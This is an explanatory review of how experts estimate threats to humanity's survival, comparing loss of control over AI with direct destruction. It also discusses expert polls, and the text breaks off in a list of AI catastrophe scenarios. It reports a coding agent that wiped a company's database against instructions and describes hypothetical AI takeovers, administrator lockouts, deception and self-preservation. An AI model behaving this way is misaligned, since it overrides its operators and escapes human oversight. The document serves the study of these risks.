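# How experts rate threats to humanity's survival: losing control of technology versus direct destruction

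## Why the end of humanity is estimated by asking experts

A global catastrophic risk is a possible event or development that would severely harm people worldwide. Researchers usually list asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some study the worst outcomes of each, in which nobody survives or the survivors never recover. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) date the field to the last two decades and call the idea of human extinction a recent invention. Naturalists mostly denied that any species could die out until Georges Cuvier (1769–1832) showed that bones from Siberia and North America belonged to mammoths and mastodons. Until the second half of the twentieth century, scientists agreed on no mechanism that could kill everyone, other than the universe slowly running out of usable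 energy.

Anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster wants to know how likely it is. Researchers can estimate the likelihood of car crashes by counting past ones, but data on the end of humanity are too scarce to settle the question. Those estimates come mostly from expert elicitation, a set procedure for obtaining judgments, often probabilities, from specialists. Among the threats to humanity, asteroids best show how far counting can go.

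### What counting can do

In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) simulated five million asteroids and comets on orbits near Earth's, using a population model that other astronomers had fitted to telescope surveys, and computed their paths over 150 years. Three hit the Earth, which gives each object a 4 in a billion chance of impact per year. Multiplying that by the roughly 22,800 real objects they infer to be at least 140 metres across gives about one impact every 11,000 years. With so few simulated hits, one more or one fewer would change the estimate to one every 8,000 or 17,000 years. Still, the result is broadly in line with earlier estimates of one impact in about 22,000 years, from 1958, and one in 25,000, from both 2021 and 2024, although the methods used were very different.

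Nesvorný and colleagues (2024), in *NEOMOD 3*, estimate that asteroids over 1 kilometre hit Earth about once every 640,000 years on average. They compared their model with crater counts on the Moon, and their curve fell between two published ones. For 10-metre objects, their impact rate was only about a quarter of the rate that other astronomers infer from fireballs in the atmosphere, and the team calls this a problem. Physical records like these let researchers notice when an estimate is wrong.

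New facts also change the estimate in a way anyone can follow. One impact in 640,000 years is a chance of about 1 in 6,400 per century. Astronomers have since worked out the paths of some 95% of the asteroids over 1 kilometre, and no known object has a meaningful chance of hitting the Earth. The remaining risk comes from the 5% not yet found, which reduces the chance to about 1 in 128,000 per century. The philosopher Toby Ord gives a similar figure, 1 in 120,000, in his book *The Precipice* (2020). ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) cites Ord's figure in his review of the field, *Extinction of the human species*.

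All this concerns impacts themselves, but there is hardly any data on how many people one would kill. Researchers have to work from old craters, volcanic eruptions and nuclear tests. Direct evidence would require a large impact on Earth, and Nugent and colleagues quote an earlier team's hope "that no large-scale terrestrial experiments occur". Some scholars think groups of people would survive even a ten-kilometre asteroid like the one that most likely killed the dinosaurs. So even for the best-measured threat, researchers have to use judgment to estimate whether humanity would survive.

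### Where the record gives out

Human extinction has never happened, so nobody can compute its frequency. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) instead use how long humans have survived to limit how high the yearly risk could be. If the risk of extinction is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. With a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been roughly one in a million, so they rule that risk out. With a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower than that. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the 1 in 87,000 figure to 1 in 870,000.

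These are ceilings on the combined risk from all natural causes, including unknown ones. But they hold only for dangers that have stayed constant or shrunk. Nobody can estimate the risk from nuclear weapons using 200,000 years in which they didn't exist. The same goes for engineered pathogens and AI. ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that for entirely unprecedented developments, researchers must often rely mainly on experts' subjective judgment. He adds that threats may also combine (a planet recovering from nuclear war might be unable to divert an asteroid), which makes probabilities even harder to assign.

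Occasionally, the event people fear from a new technology has already had the chance to happen in nature. When physicists worried that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, two of them, Hut and Rees, pointed out in 1983 that cosmic rays had been producing more violent collisions on the Earth and Moon for 4.5 billion years without any such result. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, think this record offers no reassurance, because nobody would be here to consider it if the Earth had been destroyed.

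To illustrate their general point, suppose each of a thousand planets has a 50% chance of a giant eruption, and intelligent life survives an eruption one time in ten. Then 500 planets have no eruption and 500 have one, but observers survive on only 50 of the second group. Of the 550 planets with observers, 50, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. Observers who took that 9% for the true risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows as the event gets deadlier, and it has no limit for an event that kills everyone.

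Researchers dispute how much this selection bias matters for real estimates. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that in their simplest model, where observers arise by a single chance step, it raises their upper bounds by less than a factor of two, however slow that step is. If extinction were very likely, any observers who did appear would have to appear quickly and would see a short past, whereas humans see a long one. The bounds fail only if observers take a nearly fixed time of almost 200,000 years to appear, which the researchers consider implausible. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the claim of a selection bias altogether, while granting that people could never discover in their past a catastrophe that wiped out all life. Either way, past survival does not settle how risky a new technology is. Estimates of the asteroid rate mostly avoid the bias because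 astronomers can count the asteroids still in space.

### Global catastrophe, extinction, existential catastrophe

Before asking anyone for a number, a researcher has to say what the number is about, and three terms are easy to run together.

A global catastrophe is an event that does severe harm worldwide, but there is no agreed threshold for how severe the harm must be. One proposal that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites is 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another is the death of 10% of the world's population. The 1918 influenza killed between 17 and 100 million people, or 1 to 5% of those alive, so it meets the first threshold but not the second. A nuclear war between the United States and Russia might meet both. One team of modellers estimates that such a war could kill over 5 billion people, mostly through famine after smoke dimmed the sun, but ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks it is unlikely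 to cause extinction directly.

Extinction means that no humans are left, as would happen if an asteroid impact stopped photosynthesis long enough to starve everyone. A disaster that left even a few thousand people able to feed themselves and have children would not count.

An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A worldwide tyranny that could never be overthrown would count, even if the population stayed at eight billion. Of the three terms, "existential catastrophe" is the least settled, because it depends on what one thinks humanity's potential is. Critics object that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote the common definition, has an idea of a desirable future that most people alive would not share. Two respondents can therefore have different events in mind when they answer the same question.

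The distinctions matter a lot to people who count future generations. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) assumes a population of 10 billion lasting another 1.6 million years, and calculates that extinction would forfeit 1.6 × 10¹⁶ years of life. On that view, a disaster that kills everyone is far worse than one that kills 90% of people, because it also prevents all future lives. Someone who gives little weight to people not yet born will see the two as much closer in severity.

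### What a respondent gives

The most informative answer is the probability that the event will happen by a given date. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at about one in six, and claims only to have the right order of magnitude. The date matters as much as the percentage because risk accumulates over time. A steady risk of 1 in 1,000 per year comes to about 9.5% over a century, so two experts with the same view can seem to disagree if one gives a yearly figure and the other a figure for the century. A question about the risk by 2100 also covers fewer years each time researchers ask it.

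In other studies, respondents give a severity score (how bad would it be, from 1 to 5?), a rank (which of these threats is the most serious?) or a degree of concern. An invented example shows why none of these can be converted into another. A respondent might believe that war has a 10% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, and that an engineered disease has a 1% chance of killing everyone. This respondent would rank war first by likelihood, the disease first by severity, and the two equal by expected deaths, at 1% of the population each. A reader who sees only the ranking cannot work out the probabilities, or even tell whether first place was a narrow win.

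Degrees of concern are harder to interpret, because people may also consider how soon they expect the event or whether anyone is dealing with it. The best-known rating of this sort is the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has kept since 1947. Beard and Torres recount that its board set the clock to two minutes to midnight in 1953, after the first thermonuclear tests, to 17 minutes in 1991, and to 100 seconds in 2020. The *Bulletin* calls the clock a metaphor, and those minutes can't be converted into a probability.

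Estimates given in words are also hard to compare. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Millett and Snyder-Beattie consider the likelihood of extinction by an engineered pathogen "extremely low", whereas Ord gives 1 in 30 for the coming century. They probably disagree, but "extremely low" is too vague to show by how much.

ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues (2024), in which 37.8% to 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or something equally bad. The 37.8% and 51.4% are shares of respondents, though such figures are often mistaken for the probability of extinction.

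### Medians, means and conditions

A survey produces many answers, but a published headline usually reduces them to one number. Suppose nine experts give these probabilities, again invented: 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The median, the middle answer when they are sorted, is 2%. The mean, their sum divided by nine, is 8.3%. Without the 50% answer, the median would be 1.5% and the mean 3.1%.

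No single extreme answer can move the median much. But it would also stay at 2% if the top four experts all multiplied their estimates, which seems wrong if they know something the others don't. Estimates of extinction are often lopsided, with many near zero and a few very high, so a report that gives only the mean or only the median makes the choice between them for its readers. Other methods of combining estimates can give different answers again.

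A conditional forecast is a probability given on the assumption that something else happens first. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues combine this with a conditional forecast, supposing that 0.1% of nuclear wars would end in human extinction. Multiplying Kennedy's lower figure by 0.1% gives a 1 in 3,000 chance of extinction that year, more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the risk from all natural causes. This result is only as reliable as the 0.1% figure, which is an assumption.

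Separating the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that it would cause extinction shows where experts disagree. One person may think nuclear war is 50% likely and would have a 2% chance of causing extinction, while another may think war is 2% likely and would have a 50% chance of causing extinction. Both will report a 1% risk of extinction from nuclear war, even though they disagree about how likely war is and how deadly it would be, and would want quite different things done about it.

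The two halves of such a question also require different knowledge. An expert on a hazard knows how it works. A climate modeller, for example, can estimate how much soot burning cities would send up, though modelling teams disagree about how severe the effects would be. The modeller has no special insight into whether a nuclear war will happen. An expert on forecasting, such as a superforecaster (a generalist selected for very accurate short-range forecasts), may know little about soot but has practice in turning scattered evidence into probabilities that are later scored. Neither kind of expert has a track record of predicting extinction. A study's result can therefore depend on which kind it recruits.

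### Two labels for sorting the findings

Control risk is the risk that people permanently lose the ability to direct or stop a technology, or to direct their own future, whether or not many die. For example, an AI system could permanently escape human oversight while people go on living under its decisions. Destruction risk is the risk that an event, whatever its cause, kills a large part of humanity or ends civilization, as a nuclear war could by causing a worldwide famine. These labels are a way to sort scenarios, not an established taxonomy. Most studies use other terms, and some scenarios fit both labels. For example, in the AI scenario that ÓhÉigeartaigh links most directly to extinction, people first lose control of a highly capable system, then die because it remakes their environment regardless of whether they survive.

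## The difference between losing control and being destroyed

Philosophers and risk researchers have proposed several ways of sorting catastrophes, including those that involve both loss of control and destruction. Readers can use these categories to tell whether two experts who give the same percentage have the same events in mind, and whether adding two risks together would count some disasters twice. Because this work is conceptual, it can't show how likely any catastrophe is.

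### How researchers have sorted catastrophes

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) divides existential catastrophes into four classes by how they end. In a "bang", a fairly sudden accident or attack makes intelligent life on Earth extinct. In a "crunch", humans live on but never reach what Bostrom calls posthumanity, roughly a civilization with abilities far beyond today's. In a "shriek", such a civilization arises but achieves only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable. In a "whimper", such a civilization arises but gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything people value.

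Bangs are the clearest case of destruction, and Bostrom's list of them includes nuclear war, an engineered virus and an asteroid impact. Loss of control has no class of its own. A superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) appears as both a bang and a shriek. In the bang, people ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. In the shriek, it takes over and pursues the faulty goals its programmers gave it. The programmers make the same kind of mistake in both cases, so loss of control alone doesn't determine the outcome. A world government also appears in two classes. It is a crunch if it permanently stops technological progress, and a shriek if it allows progress but wastes most of the benefits. Bostrom later offered what he considered an improved scheme in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global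 Priority* (2013).

In *The Precipice*, Ord divides existential catastrophes more simply into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. After an unrecoverable collapse, the survivors can never rebuild civilization. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilization continues in a terrible form that nobody can change, perhaps because a small group enforces it, or because people who all dislike it can't coordinate to leave it. Destruction covers extinction and most collapses, while lost control fits most naturally under dystopia, but an AI takeover could end in any of the three. Destruction can also come first and cause the loss of control. For example, survivors of a nuclear war who could never rebuild would have lost their say over humanity's long-term future.

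Bostrom and Ord sort catastrophes by outcome, whereas Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018), in *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, look at how a catastrophe unfolds. They break each scenario into a critical system that fails, a mechanism that spreads the failure worldwide, and a failure to prevent or limit the damage. A critical system is anything whose disruption could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form, from the cells of the body to the food supply. In their asteroid example, the food system fails for lack of sunlight, dust from the impact spreads the harm around the world, and people lack the technology to deflect the asteroid.

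In Avin and colleagues' classification, destruction falls under the systems that fail and how the failure spreads, while loss of control falls mostly under failures of prevention. If a pathogen escaped from a laboratory, for instance, they would look for a careless worker, an understaffed institution or weak international monitoring. Any of these would be a failure to control a dangerous technology, and the outcome would be a pandemic.

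The scheme is much less suited to a catastrophe without deaths. The team's eight example scenarios all threaten people's survival, and the only one about AI concerns its use as a weapon. If people were well fed but no longer made any decisions, there might be no failing food system or spreading disease to classify. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) still find the scheme useful for tracing which critical systems an uncontrolled AI might damage and how the damage would spread.

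### What "loss of control" means

The most widely used definition of loss of control comes from the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by a large international group of experts. The 2025 edition defined it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". This left it unclear whether a system that people could stop only with enormous effort would count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes such cases by requiring that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". Control risk is narrower, since it covers only permanent loss of control.

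Neither wording mentions deaths. The 2026 edition says experts disagree about whether outcomes as severe as human extinction are plausible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which adopts the new definition, points out that even an irreversible loss of control need not end in extinction, since people could survive in a dystopia or be completely marginalised.

Other definitions are much broader. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) counts control as lost once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) calls the term "poorly defined to date". Even a chatbot getting around one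 of its safety rules would technically qualify. On the loosest reading, loss of control has already happened, so its probability is 100%. Two experts who agree about what is likely to happen could therefore give very different percentages, which is one reason a survey's wording affects its results.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to work out what researchers mean from the disasters they describe. For *The Loss of Control Playbook*, they reviewed 130 publications and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four official or consensus definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They used these to distinguish three degrees of severity:

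- A deviation causes some harm but is easy to contain. In one real case, a coding agent wiped a company's database after people had told it not to change anything. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion of damage, which the team adapted from an American assessment of national risks.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here. In one, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl until people manage to take it offline.
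- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible. The other four scenarios belong here, and all of them end in human extinction.

None of the 12 scenarios was mild enough to be a deviation, so the team doesn't regard deviations as loss of control. This reasonably excludes everyday malfunctions, but the method has a weakness at the other end of the scale. Stix and colleagues plot each scenario by severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm), yet they use the same dollar estimate for both. No scenario can therefore score as physically mild but permanent, as a peaceful loss of control might be. Money would be a poor measure of such a scenario anyway, because an economy could grow quickly while people lost all say in it. The team left human disempowerment out of scope because of its "uncertain nature". They also concede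 that extinction is unusually easy to quantify, which may have increased its share of the concrete scenarios.

All these definitions concern control over AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from what people want for themselves, and defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A farmer can control his fields well and have a great harvest, but still go hungry because he can't cook. To be in control, people must be able to choose and revise their goals, observe what is happening and act on it, and overcome obstacles. A government with badly wrong statistics, for example, could lose control even if every official obeyed it. The organisations people rely on must also pursue compatible goals.

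On this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, for example if faulty software disrupted the food supply. Control also comes in degrees, and someone can lose it over small matters while keeping it over large ones. The definition's drawback is its breadth. Chin and colleagues accept that people have been able to lose control in this sense for a long time, so an expert using the definition would need to specify how much control was lost, and by whom, before giving a probability.

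### Disempowerment through small handovers

The 2026 edition's chapter on loss of control covers active cases, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human oversight. It leaves out passive cases, in which people give up oversight because their competitors are automating or because they trust the AI's decisions.

*Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that passive loss of control could add up to an existential catastrophe. The economy, culture and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over more of this work, the people who run these institutions have less reason to consider what everyone else wants, and everyone else has less bargaining power. An earlier version of the paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*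 (2025), stresses that this wouldn't require hostile AI, or even a single transformative advance.

Each handover can make sense on its own. Suppose a firm lets an AI system choose its suppliers because the system costs less than staff. Rivals copy the firm, and the employees who knew how to do the job leave. The firm could still take the decision back, but its costs would then be higher than its rivals'. Once companies, courts and ministries have all handed over many such decisions, people may no longer be able to take them back.

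*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) compares sudden and gradual loss of control by separating each into a hazard, an event and a consequence. In the sudden version, the hazard is a superintelligent AI, the event is that it builds bioweapons and drones, and the consequence is human extinction. In the gradual version, the hazard is AI that is good at many tasks, the event is that it displaces human workers, and the consequence is that people lose their autonomy.

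Chin compares gradual disempowerment to the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010. After traders had taken years to hand their decisions over to algorithms, a large sell order and the automated trading that followed wiped almost $1 trillion off American shares. The crash shows that a slow handover can lead to a sudden failure, but share prices rebounded within half an hour, whereas disempowerment is supposed to last.

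It is also uncertain how long a disempowered humanity would live in peace. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks people would be unlikely to survive disempowerment for long. In Chin's scenario, too, people without jobs can no longer afford what they need to live. But the process might stall before then. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of two gradual scenarios, notes that such accounts assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. A financial crisis or a popular revolt could interrupt that progress and give people a chance to regain control of decisions.

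### Control and mass death in one table

Whether people keep control and whether a large part of humanity dies are separate questions, so there are four possible combinations.

| | No mass death | Mass death |
|---|---|---|
| People keep control | No catastrophe | Nuclear war that leaders choose to fight |
| People lose control | Peaceful disempowerment | Hostile AI takeover |

In the nuclear war, leaders order the launches and the weapons work as intended. Billions may starve, but people made the decision, and the surviving governments could still disarm. In the hostile takeover, an AI system defeats every attempt to stop it and kills most or all people, deliberately or as a side effect. Under peaceful disempowerment, people have food, homes and perhaps even elections, but their choices no longer affect anything important, and they can't change that.

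The "no catastrophe" cell includes ordinary life and every disaster too small to count. Bostrom would add at least one existential catastrophe to it. He considers the possibility that the technical obstacles to posthumanity are too great, so that people stay alive and in charge but never get there. Few people would call that a catastrophe, and the cell contains no existential catastrophes for those who don't share his idea of humanity's potential.

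The rows mostly describe the cause of a disaster, such as people losing control of an AI system, and the columns its outcome, such as four billion deaths. One event can fit both a row and a column, just as a car crash can be both a brake failure and a fatal accident.

Peaceful disempowerment complicates this distinction, because losing control is then also the final harm. According to Barrett and colleagues, most researchers treat loss of control as a hazardous state that may lead to harm, but some regard it as a harm in itself, whatever happens next. A researcher who looks only for further harm might see nothing wrong with peaceful disempowerment until people started dying.

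### Cases that are hard to place

Bostrom recounts how Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally created a strain of mousepox that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones. That strain doesn't affect humans, but if a human equivalent escaped from a laboratory and killed billions, its makers would have lost control of it on the first day, and that loss of control would have caused the deaths. Yet if the epidemic ended, the survivors would direct their own future much as before. If the virus kept circulating and nobody could ever stop it, people would have permanently lost control of a technology, even though their governments still worked. Most people would probably call both versions a destruction risk, and the definitions written for AI exclude both.

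Suppose two nuclear powers let AI systems decide when to launch, and the systems escalate a minor clash into a full exchange. Stix and colleagues treat an AI system that escalates a conflict into mutual bombing as bounded loss of control, because the consequences would usually be containable or at least limited to certain regions. People might lose control of the weapons for only an hour, but they couldn't recall missiles already launched. Afterwards, the survivors could dismantle the systems and govern themselves. The deaths make this a destruction risk, but it's a control risk only if losing control of an irreversible decision counts as a permanent loss of control. An expert on nuclear war and an expert on AI might each include this scenario in their estimates, and anyone who added the two would count it twice.

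A dictatorship that uses AI to make itself impossible to overthrow is a control risk, because everyone else permanently loses the ability to direct their own future. It doesn't meet the 2026 edition's definition of loss of control, because the AI systems do what their owners want. Bostrom classes a similar regime, founded by the people who control the first superintelligence, as a "shriek", and Ord would call it an unrecoverable dystopia.

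Chin and colleagues would reply that control is always relative to someone, so the dictators have it and their subjects don't. That is correct, but it doesn't settle how to answer a question about whether "humanity" will lose control. Permanence also matters. Bostrom considers a decade-long Nazi-style regime horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover.

### Why the two risks can't simply be added

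Take an invented expert who thinks there is a 10% chance that people will permanently lose control of AI this century. If they do, the expert puts the chance of mass death at 50%. If they don't, there is still a 2% chance of mass death from war, disease or anything else. Multiplying these out gives the probability of each combination:

| | No mass death | Mass death | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People keep control | 88.2% | 1.8% | 90% |
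| People lose control | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Total | 93.2% | 6.8% | 100% |

The chance of mass death is 5% + 1.8% = 6.8%. The chance of at least one of the two outcomes is 5% + 5% + 1.8% = 11.8%. Adding the 10% chance of losing control to the 6.8% chance of mass death gives 16.8%, which is too high because it counts the 5% chance of a deadly loss of control twice.

If the expert had published only the headline figures, readers could not have calculated the 11.8%. The chance of either outcome could have been anywhere from 10%, if every mass death followed a loss of control, to 16.8%, if none did. Readers also need the overlap, or the conditional forecast used to calculate it.

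Suppose a second expert accepts all the same numbers, but thinks mass death would follow a loss of control 90% of the time. The chance of mass death rises to 10.8%, but the chance of either outcome stays at 11.8%, because the extra deaths all happen in futures where people have already lost control. The two experts would give the same answer to a question about "catastrophe" that covered both outcomes, but quite different answers to a question about deaths.

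Most of the first expert's estimated risk of mass death comes from loss of control. If loss of control were impossible, that estimate would fall from 6.8% to 2%. Ranking control and destruction as competing causes would hide this connection.

### Whether the distinction is worth keeping

The distinction is worth keeping partly because the warning signs differ. Nobody could overlook billions of deaths, but Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem" because it may be hard to say when it happened. Statistics on deaths or income could look excellent throughout a gradual disempowerment. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, whom Chin and colleagues cite, propose monitoring AI systems for seven indicators, including deception, self-preservation and the unauthorised acquisition of resources. These might give early warning of a takeover, but they can't predict an asteroid impact or a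 war that leaders choose to fight.

The two risks also differ in what people can undo. Deaths are permanent, but survivors can often rebuild, as populations have after terrible wars and epidemics. Under peaceful disempowerment, everyone might still be alive, but by definition they could never regain their influence. People can reverse many early handovers, though with some sacrifice. The remedies differ too. Emergency food production could save lives after an asteroid impact, an eruption or a nuclear war, but it wouldn't help restore people's influence over their institutions.

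The first objection to the distinction is that its boundaries are unclear. Control comes in degrees, and people already delegate a great deal to governments, markets and machines that they can't individually direct. Nobody has shown where along that scale disempowerment begins. Under Chin and colleagues' definition, extinction is itself a kind of lost control, because an entity that no longer exists can't set goals.

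The harder objection is that control risk, like existential catastrophe, depends on which futures people consider bad. Bostrom concedes this about shrieks. If a desirable future must include as many as possible of the people alive today, he notes, then even a smooth transition to posthumanity in eighty years would be an existential catastrophe, because most of them would be dead by then. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whose work Chin and colleagues discuss, questions whether control is always good, since control over others can amount to slavery. Someone who would gladly leave major decisions to a wise and benevolent AI might consider the outcome in the "peaceful disempowerment" cell a good one.

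These objections apply most strongly to a single, unexplained percentage for "loss of control". A researcher can reduce the ambiguity by specifying who loses control, over what and for how long, then asking separately how many people die. Respondents may still disagree about whether the result is a catastrophe, but they will be judging the same event. Asking only about deaths would avoid most of the dispute over values, but the estimate would then exclude peaceful disempowerment.

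## Small polls of people who study catastrophic risk

In four polls from 2008 to 2026, people who study catastrophic risk asked one another about quite different events: deaths from particular hazards, AI that leaves the future much worse than it could have been, the form an AI catastrophe would take, and extinction or disempowerment by 2100. The three polls with a known sample size each had between 44 and 75 respondents, most of whom worked on these dangers because they already took them seriously. The results are therefore good evidence of what these specialists believe and how they divide the risk between scenarios, but poor evidence of what experts in general believe.

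### Killing many and killing everyone

The 2008 poll took place at a four-day conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, report the participants' best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. They call the survey informal, and give neither the number of respondents nor the response rate. These are the medians:

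| Hazard | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Single biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Single biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
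| Single biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| All causes together | – | – | 19% |

AI ranks seventh of the eight hazards in likelihood of killing a million people, but ties for first in likelihood of killing everyone, alongside weapons made with molecular nanotechnology (a hypothetical way of building things atom by atom). By contrast, participants thought a natural pandemic twice as likely as an engineered one to kill a million people, half as likely to kill a billion, and one-fortieth as likely to cause extinction.

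Dividing the extinction median by the billion-death median gives a rough estimate of how likely participants thought it was that a disaster that killed at least a billion people would kill everyone. The result is 100% for AI, 50% for nanotechnology weapons, 20% for an engineered pandemic, 10% for nuclear war and 1% for a natural pandemic. The estimate is rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

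The rows also measure different things. For wars, participants estimated total deaths over 92 years, but for pandemics they considered only the biggest one. Many smaller wars could together kill a million people, so the 98% for wars and the 60% for natural pandemics aren't directly comparable.

Every question was about deaths, so someone who expected AI to take over without killing anyone would have had to answer 0% for AI. Participants could add their own risks, though, and several suggested a totalitarian world government, which would be a control risk if it were permanent. Others added climate disasters, resource shortages and threats that nobody can yet specify.

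Sandberg and Bostrom advise taking the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the medians could be too high. They also suspect unpacking bias, in which people give a higher total when someone lists the parts of a risk separately. Another bias they suspect is the availability heuristic, in which people judge an event likely because examples come easily to mind. Bostrom later described the respondents as mainly academic experts whose views might not represent the wider expert community.

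The 19% figure is close to Ord's one in six, but this is weak confirmation because Ord was estimating existential catastrophe over the following century, not extinction by 2100. Aird (2020), who collected such estimates in a database, also warns that they are unlikely to be independent, because many of the estimators had probably seen each other's figures. The database also includes much lower estimates, such as the philosopher Will MacAskill's 1% for existential risk this century and a median of 1% for extinction by 2100 from users of the forecasting site Metaculus.

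Ratings of individual hazards have also changed. Nanotechnology weapons tied with AI in 2008, but in 2020 Ord included nanotechnology in a category of other human-made risks and gave the whole category a 1 in 50 chance. It's unclear whether this reflects new evidence or a change in what people in the field were talking about.

### Too little research, or systems that don't do as intended

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger polled people working on long-term risks from AI. He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff are unusually pessimistic about AI. He and his contacts sent the survey to about 117 people at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, two university centres and the funder Open Philanthropy, as well as to people who had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four replied, or about 38%. The number of recipients is an estimate because the survey reached OpenAI's staff through an 85-person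 chat channel, with a request that only those who fitted the description reply.

Bensinger asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity hadn't done enough technical AI safety research. The median answer was 20% and the mean was about 30%. Bensinger also asked how likely the same outcome was to result from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended. The median answer was 30% and the mean was about 40%.

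To answer the research question, respondents had to compare the actual future with one in which people made a huge research effort. Bensinger suggested imagining ten thousand top researchers working together for 200 years. If even that effort wouldn't prevent a disaster, the disaster isn't the result of too little research, although it may still result from AI systems not doing what their deployers intended. One respondent gave 26% for too little research and 66% for AI systems not doing what their deployers intended, for this sort of reason. Perhaps researchers will solve the problem but the builders of the first powerful system will ignore the solution, or perhaps there is no solution.

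Of the 43 people who gave single figures, 29 gave the intentions question a higher probability. Five gave it a lower one, including one who thought that such a vast research effort might also fix failures of cooperation between people, and so prevent disasters in which no AI system had disobeyed anyone. The 44th respondent gave only ranges, 10–50% and 10–90%, and objected that precise probabilities don't help people who are trying to solve the problem themselves.

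The intentions question comes closer to measuring control risk than anything in the 2008 survey, but it doesn't cover a dictator whose AI systems obeyed him perfectly, even if his rule were permanent. It also doesn't distinguish extinction from a future in which people survive but have little say in what happens.

Bensinger told readers to be cautious, because people's views may have affected whether they replied and many respondents said their numbers were unstable. Some may also have leaned towards his view that the risk was high, because they knew he held it or had followed an online argument that led to the poll. Even so, the results fell short of his prediction that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would give more than 10% on roughly the research question. Only 11 of the 19 respondents from those organisations did.

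One reader wondered what "drastically less" meant, since losing 0.1% of an enormous future might be drastic in absolute terms. Bensinger replied that he meant a large relative loss, and that no respondent had reported confusion. But he considered losing a tenth of humanity's potential an existential catastrophe, while the reader thought some people would call keeping 90% a triumph. Bensinger agreed that stating a threshold would probably have been better.

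### Which AI catastrophe?

Nine months earlier, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, had asked a similar group what form an AI catastrophe would take. They contacted 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied, or 56%. Respondents were to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then give the probability of each of five scenarios:

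- **Superintelligence.** A single AI system with goals hostile to humanity rapidly becomes able to dominate the world.
- **Influence-seeking AI.** Developers accidentally train many systems to seek influence. Once these are capable enough, people die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
- **Easily measured goals.** AI systems pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence.
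- **War.** People fight a war that wouldn't have been catastrophic without developments in AI.
- **Misuse.** Someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe, other than in such a war.

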